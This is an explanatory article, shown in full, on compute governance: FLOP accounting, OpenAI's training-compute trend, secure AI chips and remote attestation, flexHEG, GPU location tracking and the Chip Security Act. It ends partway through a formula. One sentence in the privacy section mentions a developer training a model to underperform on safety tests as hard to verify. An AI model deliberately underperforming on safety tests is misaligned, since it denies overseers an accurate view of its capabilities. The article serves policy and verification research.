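# Early proposals to govern AI through computing power, 2020 to 2022

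## Computing power as an input to AI, and how it was seen before 2020

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge about it, to pursue the aims of AI policy. "Compute" is the field's term for the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The idea became widely known in October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it predates both those restrictions and the term "compute governance". Between 2020 and 2022, a small group of researchers proposed security features for AI chips, standard accounts of the computing power that projects use, public computing for universities, controls on the chip supply chain, checks by cloud companies, and an arms control agreement that would involve counting chips. These proposals all depend on the assumptions that computing power matters a great deal to AI and that outsiders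 can see and count it.

### What a chip does when a model is trained

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. To train a network, a developer feeds it examples. For each example, a chip runs the input through the network to produce an answer (the forward pass), then works backward to find how each number should change to improve the answer (the backward pass). Training often goes through the whole dataset many times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and each such arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

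The total for a training run is a matter of simple arithmetic. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a short analysis of how much computing power AI training had used since 2012, includes the example of ResNet, a network that recognises images. One forward pass takes 11.4 billion multiply-and-add pairs, and each pair counts as two operations. The forward and backward passes together cost three times as much as the forward pass alone. The developers showed the network 1.2 million images, 128 times each:

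11.4 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 128 ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP

Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, pointed out that people use the word "compute" for both a quantity of operations, measured in FLOP, and a speed, measured in FLOP per second. OpenAI's preferred unit, the petaflop/s-day, is the quantity of work done by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or about 10²⁰ operations. The difference matters for policy because a rule about chips has to refer to speed, while a rule about training runs has to refer to a total. A developer with slow chips can still reach a high total by using more of them or running them for longer. Heim also noted that speed doesn't fully describe a chip, because memory and the connections between components limit performance too.

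Running a finished model is called inference. A single answer takes far less compute than training, but OpenAI wrote in 2018 that inference already accounted for most neural-network computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites later estimates that inference used 60 per cent of the energy Google spent on machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and made up around 90 per cent of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. Companies can move chips between training and inference, so a count of a company's chips indicates what it could train but not what it has trained.

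### Accelerators, data centres and rented computing

The central processor of an ordinary computer has a few powerful cores that handle a few tasks at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) spreads its work over many cores in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the same design happened to suit neural networks, which require many identical multiplications. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, described a trade-off that has shaped the market since. The more narrowly a designer fits a chip to one kind of calculation, the faster it performs that calculation and the less else it can do. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is more specialized than a GPU, and the term "AI accelerator" covers both.

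Accelerators were hard to compare, even with a common unit such as FLOP per second. Google claimed that its TPU performed inference 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs and CPUs. Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, replied that Google had left Nvidia's newest chips out of the comparison. Hwang found no common industry scheme for settling such disputes.

Large training runs take place in data centres because they need thousands of accelerators working together, along with enough power and cooling to run them. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Amazon announced in 2023, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Few developers own such facilities. Most rent from a cloud provider, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China. Renting was already normal in 2020, when Brundage, Avin and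 colleagues observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that even large AI labs relied mainly on cloud computing for some or all of their work.

### The other inputs

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. A network learns from data. Algorithms are the procedures, including the network's design and training method. Skilled people produce and combine the other inputs.

These inputs spread in different ways. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and many people can use it at once. A developer can keep both secret for a time, but others can steal them, and publication is hard to undo. Sastry and colleagues pointed to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. People also take their knowledge with them when they change employer or emigrate. Governments can influence that movement through visas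 and education funding, but civil liberties rightly limit how far they can go. Nobody has a good unit for measuring talent either. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary by field. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place at a time, and while one user occupies it, another cannot.

Most earlier writers who compared AI with nuclear weapons had concluded that AI's inputs were too diffuse for similar controls, because code and knowledge cannot be guarded the way uranium can. Computing hardware was an obvious reason to reconsider, since it is a physical input that inspectors could count.

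### OpenAI's trend line

OpenAI published its analysis on 16 May 2018. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who led the work, chose compute partly because it was "unusually quantifiable", while progress in data and algorithms was hard to track. They measured the compute used to train a single model because they thought this figure was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were. The speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre would have been easier to look up but less informative.

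OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. When a publication described the network in enough detail, it counted the operations directly, as in the ResNet example. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and by the training time, assuming that the chips had achieved about a third of that speed. Both methods could be used for AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the modern AI boom. Its developers had trained it on two GPUs for five to six days, which gives about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the chip-time method, while the direct count gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The two methods did not always agree so closely, and OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three.

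Even an error of that size would barely change the result. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in 2017, training compute grew 300,000-fold. The fitted trend was a doubling every 3.4 months. (OpenAI first gave 3.5 months, the figure in early coverage such as Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018).) Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold over the same period. Better chips explained part of the difference, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

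OpenAI's choice of systems is weaker than its arithmetic. It selected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were documented in enough detail for an estimate. The selection therefore shows the most compute-intensive work, and OpenAI was open about what it left out. The Transformer, the network design behind later language models, was a very important idea that took little compute to develop. The original 2017 experiments used about 0.089 petaflop/s-days, which is less than ResNet had needed and, on OpenAI's figures, roughly a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

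Within two months, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit this growth but thought the limit was some way off, because the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world's hardware budget was about a trillion dollars a year. Growth continued, but at a slower rate.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
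|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 2012 | about 2 years | 1.4-fold | OpenAI, addendum |
| 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | about 11-fold | OpenAI |
| 2012 to mid-2021 | 6.2 months | about 4-fold | Heim |
| 2010 to March 2023 | 5.6 months | about 4-fold | Sastry and colleagues |

Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every 6.2 months multiplies it by about 800. OpenAI's estimate was higher probably partly because its series ended with AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaZero, two exceptionally large projects, and large values at the end of a short series steepen the fitted line. Even the slower rate far exceeds the growth in computing power per dollar, which Sastry and colleagues estimate doubles every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by using larger clusters and spending more money.

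Meanwhile, the amount of compute needed for a given result was falling. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the number of operations needed to train a network to AlexNet's level of performance dropped by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, from about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10¹⁶. Any policy based on a fixed amount of compute has to account for this, because the same amount yields more capability each year.

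OpenAI's 2018 post called for immediate work on safety and the malicious use of AI. A 2019 addendum, which extended the data back to 1959, suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming expensive. Neither text proposed regulating AI through compute.

### Hwang's case for hardware as a lever

Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, had come closer to that proposal in March 2018, two months before OpenAI's post. He complained that policy writing treated computing power only as a quantity whose growth had made AI possible. A 2016 White House report, for example, mentioned it only in passing, as one of three enabling factors. Hwang thought that the kind of hardware, where it was and who made it would affect who could use AI and who could govern it.

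Hwang expected training and inference to happen increasingly in different places. Training the most complex models would remain in a few large facilities, among those who could afford to own or rent them. Inference would spread to phones, cameras and cars as specialised chips became cheaper and used less power. This would partly help privacy, because a phone that sorts its owner's photographs doesn't have to send them to a company's servers. But it would also let people misuse AI without going through a cloud service, where someone might notice and stop them. A flaw in a model built into a chip is also hard to repair after the chip is sold. Hwang inferred that regulators might place more duties on the companies that create models, to be met before the models are distributed.

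His forecast about training has held up well, but the one about inference has held only for small models. By 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, serving a frontier model to many users took thousands of chips in specialised data centres.

Hwang also noticed that compute could substitute for data. A system that learns by playing against itself, or in a simulated world, generates its own examples, so the constraint becomes the cost of computing. He expected this to favour companies such as Google and Facebook, which already had a lot of computing power.

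In his conclusion he called hardware "one tangible point of control", arguing that its production was more centralised than that of software or data, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. He named mostly existing instruments: export controls, trade policy, subsidies for domestic chip-making, secure access to computing for companies and governments, and technical standards. He left largely open the question of how a government would learn what a given set of chips was doing, which became the central difficulty for later writers.

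He also doubted that the opportunity would last. Researchers were working on systems that learn from a handful of examples or carry knowledge from one task to another, and success could reduce the need for compute. Controlling compute might even speed this up, since anyone worried about access to hardware has a reason to find ways to do without it. The later efficiency figures partly support that worry, but so far developers at the frontier have used their efficiency gains to build more capable models and have kept buying chips.

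### How much compute mattered

AI researchers disagreed about the premise. Brundage and colleagues referred readers to two short essays from March 2019, one on each side of the argument.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. These programs improved for a while and then stalled, and simpler methods that relied on search or learning overtook them once computing became cheap enough.

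The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity was still part of the process but had moved to a different place in it. Networks that label images work because people designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and people still choose the network, the training procedure and the labels. Brooks also considered the reliance on more computation an unsustainable way to make progress, because Moore's law was slowing, power consumption was rising, and only very large companies could now pay for the computation that many networks required.

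Later evidence has favoured Sutton on the value of scale. From 2020 onwards, researchers documented "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. Brooks's first point still holds, because better network designs, such as the human-invented Transformer, get more out of each additional unit of compute.

Governing AI through compute requires only that the most capable systems of the day take more computing power than most people can obtain, not that Sutton's general law of progress holds. Brooks agreed that they did, and it was one of his complaints. His doubt about whether the expense could continue matters more for policy, because it amounts to Hwang's worry that compute might not remain a usable means of governing AI.

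### The organisations involved

The people who turned these observations into proposals worked at a handful of institutions and often wrote together. Of the nineteen people who signed the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, ten had also signed the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues. Five groups of institutions recur:

- OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, which Synced in 2018 still described as a non-profit research institute.
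- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group on AI policy, at that time part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, which studies technology and national security.
- Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which publishes the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. As the blog post *60 years of AI compute moores law* (2019) shows in a quotation, the 2019 edition repeated OpenAI's 3.4-month figure.
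- Two centres at the University of Cambridge with several researchers in common, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

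## The 2020 report on verifiable claims and its proposal for secure AI chips

An early proposal for security features in AI chips appeared in April 2020, as one section of a much broader report by Brundage and colleagues, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether a company followed its own. The report collected methods for checking this. It noted that people trust aeroplanes because of the laws, institutions and engineering practices behind airline safety, and that this trust has little to do with manufacturers' publicity.

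The project began in April 2019 with a workshop in San Francisco for 35 people from universities, AI companies and civil society organisations. They included Tim Hwang and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had trained neural networks inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor. The original subject was trust in AI development generally. The authors narrowed it while writing, partly in response to reviewers, to stay within their expertise.

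The report lists 59 authors from 30 institutions. Specialists drafted the parts on their own subjects, and the authors noted that, except for the five lead authors, being listed did not imply endorsement of every part. Outside reviewers read particular portions, but nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole report. The author list is therefore weak evidence that many experts in 2020 wanted secure AI chips.

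### Verifiable claims and the ten recommendations

Brundage and colleagues defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can use evidence and arguments to judge as more or less likely to be true. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which requires a mathematical proof. For example, a user might want evidence that a translation service keeps documents private, and an AI developer might want evidence that a competitor isn't cutting corners on safety. The report makes ten recommendations for producing such evidence.

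| | Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study how to conduct and fund third-party audits | A coalition of interested parties |
| 2 | Run "red team" exercises, in which testers look for flaws as an attacker would | AI developers |
| 3 | Try out rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws | AI developers |
| 4 | Share more information about AI incidents | AI developers |
| 5 | Develop record-keeping requirements for safety-critical AI | Standards bodies, universities, industry |
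| 6 | Support research into how AI systems reach their outputs | AI developers, research funders |
| 7 | Develop and share tools for training on private data | AI developers |
| 8 | Develop security features for AI accelerators, or agree on good practice for secure hardware | Industry, universities |
| 9 | Measure the computing power used in one project in great detail | One or more AI labs |
| 10 | Pay for more computing power for academic researchers | Government funders |

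The last three concern hardware. The report also contains a short passage on cloud providers and an appendix on arms control.

The report acknowledges that verifiable claims have limits. Narrow properties, such as a score on one safety test, are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about, such as safety itself. People may also not use a method of checking even when one exists. And when a check exposes a false claim, the people it harmed may lack the power to force a correction, which is one reason the report gives for needing regulation. The first limit matters especially for secure chips, because hardware can show which program ran but not whether running it was a good idea.

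### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. A secure enclave protects the code and data inside it, even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. iPhones with facial recognition, for example, keep face data in one. The best-known version for servers in 2020 was Intel's SGX. It sets aside a region of memory that only code in the enclave can use, and it encrypts data on the way to and from the memory chips, according to *Citadel* (2021), a paper about a system for training models on several parties' private data.

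Isolation alone doesn't help a distant customer. A hospital that sends patient records to a rented machine needs to know that the machine really has an enclave and that the enclave is running the agreed program. Remote attestation provides this assurance in four steps:

1. **Protected key.** The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the processor, where ordinary software cannot read it, and vouches for the matching public key.
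2. **Measurement.** When a program loads into the enclave, the processor computes a hash of its initial code and data. A hash is a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint, since even a tiny change to the program produces a different one.
3. **Signature.** The hospital sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the hash and the number together, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
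4. **Check.** The hospital confirms that the signature comes from a genuine processor and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. If both are right, it opens an encrypted connection to the enclave and sends the records.

The internet's standards body has since named the parties, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains. The machine is the "attester", whoever examines its evidence is the "verifier", and whoever acts on the result is the "relying party". The last two can be different organisations, so a regulator, for instance, could rely on checks by a specialist company.

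All of this depends on the manufacturer, which issues the keys. Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, acknowledged that trusting Intel was a strong assumption. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the same point about current systems, where attestation still requires trust in the hardware vendor and its supply chain. A hospital may accept that, but a government checking on a rival has more reason to object if the vendor is based in the rival's territory.

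Enclaves had also failed before. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had sometimes invalidated the assumptions behind enclaves' security claims, but argued that enclaves still helped defenders focus their efforts and forced attackers to take relatively extreme measures. This argument is fair if the attacker is a thief with a limited budget, but much weaker if the attacker is a government with thousands of the chips in its own buildings.

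### What the ResNet-32 test measured

Brundage and colleagues cited one result from Song's group at Berkeley to show how much the protection reduced performance. The group had built Myelin, a system for training neural networks inside an SGX enclave, and tested it on two small image-recognition networks, ResNet-32 and VGG9. An epoch is one complete pass through the training images.

| Network | How the group trained it | Minutes per epoch | Accuracy |
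|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | No protection | 12.3 | 92.4% |
| ResNet-32 | Enclave only | 11.4 | 92.4% |
| ResNet-32 | Enclave and differential privacy | 12.9 | 90.8% |
| VGG9 | No protection | 6.12 | 89.5% |
| VGG9 | Enclave only | 6.68 | 89.5% |
| VGG9 | Enclave and differential privacy | 6.68 | 84.4% |

The 2020 report gives only the first and third rows. They imply a time overhead of

(12.9 − 12.3) / 12.3 ≈ 4.9 per cent

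or about 45 extra minutes over the 75 epochs of training, which would otherwise have taken a little over 15 hours. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points.

The fuller results suggest that differential privacy made the network less accurate, although a reader of the 2020 report could easily attribute the loss to the enclave. Differential privacy, which Myelin applied by default, adds random noise during training to limit how much the finished model can reveal about any one example. When Hynes and colleagues left the noise out, both networks were exactly as accurate inside the enclave as outside it.

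The time figure doesn't isolate the enclave's effect either. Without differential privacy, ResNet-32 trained faster inside the enclave than outside it. An enclave cannot speed up arithmetic, so the gain presumably came from Myelin's software, which generated optimised code for each network. VGG9 was about 9 per cent slower in the enclave. The test shows only that the overhead was low enough to be practical for a small network on one processor. That was still valuable, because methods that compute directly on encrypted data were 1,000 to 10,000 times slower than unprotected computing.

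The test provides little evidence about large models because it used a single Intel processor and 50,000 images, each 32 pixels square. Hynes and colleagues attributed the low overhead to calculations that mostly stayed in the processor's own fast memory and so avoided the delay of encryption. *Citadel* cites a two- to threefold slowdown from SGX's memory encryption and notes that the limited size of the protected memory usually limits performance. A large training run also spreads its work over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, and the Berkeley group did not test the protection of that traffic.

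### Why AI accelerators lacked enclaves

By 2020, researchers had run machine learning in enclaves on ordinary processors and had adapted the idea to GPUs. Others had kept the sensitive part of a calculation in an enclave and sent the rest to a faster, unprotected chip. As far as Brundage and colleagues reported, nobody had used enclaves on hardware designed specifically for machine learning, such as Google's TPU.

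The report gave an economic explanation. A company pays to design a security feature once for each chip design and recovers the cost from every copy it sells. Intel could spread that cost over a huge number of processors, but many developers of AI accelerators were small companies that replaced their designs often and made each one in limited numbers, so their cost per chip would be high. Some accelerators were also laid out so differently that an enclave might not suit them, and their designers would have to invent something else. The report therefore recommended that, if secure accelerators proved impractical, industry and universities should at least agree on how to use untrusted ones safely.

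The economic obstacle has since shrunk. Nvidia came to dominate the design of AI chips, and it sells so many accelerators that it can spread the cost of a security feature across them, much as Intel did.

Brundage and colleagues were most hopeful about guaranteeing that a model would never leave a particular chip. The developer would use remote attestation to confirm that the chip was genuine before sending anything, and would encrypt the model so that only that chip could decrypt it. A company could then let a customer run a model in a data centre that the company didn't trust, without giving the customer a copy to steal or alter. Brundage and colleagues thought more complex privacy and security policies could build on this guarantee.

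### From protecting the chip's user to checking on its owner

In 2021 Shahar Avin, one of the lead authors, and several colleagues made the general case for checking developers' claims in the journal *Science*. The hardware part of the proposal made more progress in commercial products, under the name "confidential computing". Intel, AMD and Arm extended protection from single programs to whole virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent. Nvidia added similar features to its data-centre GPUs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that the GPU versions did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. At that point the feature could protect a model small enough for one GPU but not a frontier training run.

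Companies buy confidential computing to protect their own secrets, and the 2020 section on secure chips was also mainly concerned with theft. The Berkeley researchers treated the machine's operator as a possible enemy, but one who wanted to read the data, and they assumed that nobody could get inside the processor itself. Later writers wanted chips to produce evidence about their owners. The 2020 report anticipated this use when it suggested that hardware could help show how an organisation was using its computing power, but it did not address whether a chip could resist an owner determined to defeat it. Such an owner has possession of the chip and plenty of time to attack it, and may be a state.

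That question was central to a workshop in August 2024, where specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed what they called hardware-enabled mechanisms: functions built into chips or servers that report on their use or enforce a rule about it. In the resulting paper, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, described four uses:

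- Chips could produce trustworthy reports about a training run, such as how much compute it took, without revealing the model.
- Encrypted connections between chips could show which ones were working together and, if regulations required it, limit their number.
- A chip could report where it was, so that its owner could prove that nobody had diverted it to a forbidden country.
- A chip could stop working unless it held a valid licence, which would give regulators a means of enforcement after the sale.

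The authors wanted protection against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors", and they listed it among the unsolved problems.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, based on a concept by David Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. Petrie and colleagues proposed sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out, and it could encrypt them and sign statements about them.

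Suppose two governments agree that neither will train a model with more than a certain number of operations. The guarantee processors in a data centre would count the operations their AI chips performed and exchange the counts over authenticated connections. Together they would produce a signed statement that training the model had used fewer operations than the limit. The other government would learn this, but not the exact number or how the model worked.

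If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate tamper-detection system would erase the signing key, so the chip could no longer make believable statements. The system could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Whether destroying the chip is necessary depends on the promise. Evidence of tampering is enough to verify what chips did in the past, because a cheat would risk discovery. A promise about the future needs stronger protection, because an owner who no longer cared about discovery could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the AI chip.

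The guarantee processor could optionally enforce a set of rules. It would refuse work that broke them, and it would block the chip if the owner failed to install regular updates, for example every three months. Either the owner alone or a group of states acting together could have the power to change the rules.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compared four ways to add these functions.

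| Method | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Build them into the AI chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Takes years, needs the manufacturer, cannot reach existing chips |
| Add or replace a component, such as the network card | Quicker, works on existing chips | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
| Change the firmware, the chip's built-in code | Quick, runs on the chip itself | Usually needs the manufacturer's signature, hard for outsiders to audit |
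| Run software on the server's main processors | Easiest for outsiders to develop | Relies on whatever security the hardware already has |

They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They estimated that the transition to built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. That includes one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, and then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier AI development. Even a manufacturer that had started when they wrote, in April 2025, would have missed the 2027 target, finishing the transition between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. They therefore concentrated on options that could be deployed sooner, such as a modified network card.

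A year later flexHEG was still a research project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility, classes remote attestation and software-based location checks as near-term. On-chip meters for computing power, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches are still in research and development, although they are the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), developers can already protect a model's parameters on current hardware, but most of that hardware does not support full governance by the chip itself. The 2020 goal of protecting models from theft is therefore much closer than the later goal of making chip owners keep their commitments.

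### Privacy, abuse and security

Critics can object to these mechanisms even if they work. O'Gara and colleagues warned that badly designed ones could let governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity, and that companies might fear for their trade secrets. The technical response, as in the two-government example, is to have chips reveal a single fact and keep everything else encrypted. This works well for simple quantities but is harder for questions such as whether a developer has trained a model to underperform on safety tests, which Petrie and colleagues considered very difficult to check without looking closely at the work.

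Petrie and colleagues also acknowledged that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse. They made two main replies. The first was that any enforced rule could require the approval of several major states, so that no government could use it for its own political ends. The second was that a system that only verified claims would give states no new power to coerce, since determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. Requiring joint approval gives states some protection against one another but gives citizens little, because governments that disagree about much else may agree on a rule that suits them all. And even if determined states can already carry out such surveillance, it becomes more likely when the equipment is already in every data centre, because it then takes less effort.

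Security features can also introduce weaknesses. A manufacturer or government might hide a backdoor in the guarantee processor to spy on users or switch off their chips. To guard against this, Petrie and colleagues proposed making the processor's design open source and having inspectors take sample chips apart to confirm that they match it. They also kept the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. These measures help against hidden controls, but in the enforced version, where chips stop working without regular updates, whoever approves the updates can still shut down a data centre by withholding them.

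Even a perfectly secure mechanism could assess only the computation, so it could not distinguish someone searching software for vulnerabilities to repair from someone searching for vulnerabilities to exploit. Petrie and colleagues accepted this limit and expected governments to keep using inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, partly because some chips would always remain outside the system.

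### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks have come closest to becoming a legal requirement because they help enforce existing US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. US authorities believe that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of these chips there through other countries.

The usual technical method relies on the speed of signals. A server in a known place sends a random number to the chip, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Congestion and indirect routes can also delay a reply, so a slow one doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Without the signature, a different machine near the server could answer instead.

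In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that can estimate the location of GPUs. A program on the customer's servers collects data about the GPUs, and the system estimates their position from that data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

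To calm fears of a backdoor, Nvidia made the program open source, left its installation to customers and gave it no ability to disable a chip. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that, because installation was optional, a smuggler could decline to install it.

Nvidia narrowed that gap on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the system covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia also planned physical inspections but had disclosed no penalties. The coverage is still small, since O'Gara and colleagues gave a similar number as an example of how many chips one frontier developer uses to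 train its models.

Legislators had been working on a more general rule, the Chip Security Act. They introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Its supporters on the committee presented it as a location-verification law (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), but the text was more permissive. It gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition broad enough to include periodic audits at the customer's site. ZDNet Korea also reported that the bill did not force manufacturers to install tracking or remote shut-off (*칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, argued that audits should be random or at very short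 notice, since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require tracking from foreign customers is stronger evidence that some form of it is feasible, but it doesn't show whether tracking would still work if an owner tampered with the chip or the software.

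By early December 2026 the bill was close to passage. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The chip bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so an exporter might be able to comply by monitoring inventory, without any new function in the chip.

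## Measuring and reporting the computing power used in training

Brundage and colleagues also proposed that AI developers carefully measure how much compute their own projects used. Developers could have started at once, whereas secure chips would take years of engineering. Many developers already gave such figures in research papers so that others could compare and repeat their experiments, but they had no standard way to produce them, which made comparison difficult.

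### The request for one full account

The 2020 report gives several reasons why counting operations is hard. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and developers often mix these within one training run, using shorter numbers where they can to save time. An 8-bit operation needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one, but each adds one FLOP to the total. A project may also use several kinds of chip, or start from a pretrained model (a network that has already been trained), in which case it is unclear whether to count the earlier training. As a result, even a developer willing to disclose its compute use could not give a figure that outsiders could compare with another company's.

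Brundage and colleagues asked only that one or more AI laboratories account for the computing power used in a single project as completely as they could, and then report whether others could use the same methods. They did not call for everyone to report in such detail, because full accounts would cost money, might make sense only to experts, and might be workable only for projects with simple training procedures. They also left open who should see the accounts, since companies have trade secrets and government laboratories have security concerns. They were more hopeful about adoption, because a few companies with very large data centres handled a growing share of computing and could introduce a good method for much of the field.

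A year later, researchers at Google did something close to this exercise. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) lists the chips, training time, power use and total operations for four of Google's large language models and for OpenAI's GPT-3. It covers final training runs but leaves out most of the experiments that led up to them, which the researchers said developers rarely, if ever, report.

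They also showed that an outside estimate can be badly wrong. Other researchers had estimated the energy that Google used in an automated search for a better network design. These researchers assumed that Google had run the search on full-size tasks, but it had used small trial ones. Their energy figure was about 19 times too high for a typical data centre, and their emissions figure was 88 times too high for Google's more efficient ones.

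### Two estimates for GPT-3

Where developers publish no total, researchers use the two methods from OpenAI's 2018 analysis: they count operations, or they multiply chips by time. For language models, the operation count has become a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that it processes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the factor of 6 much as OpenAI derived its ResNet figure, by counting two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that the backward pass takes more computation because the chip has to calculate, at each layer, both how to change that layer's parameters and how much of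 the error to pass back to the layer before it.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10²³ because it uses a slightly more exact parameter count. Both figures leave out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. OpenAI considered this acceptable because attention typically used less than 10 per cent of the compute.

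The chip-time method needs no knowledge of the network:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

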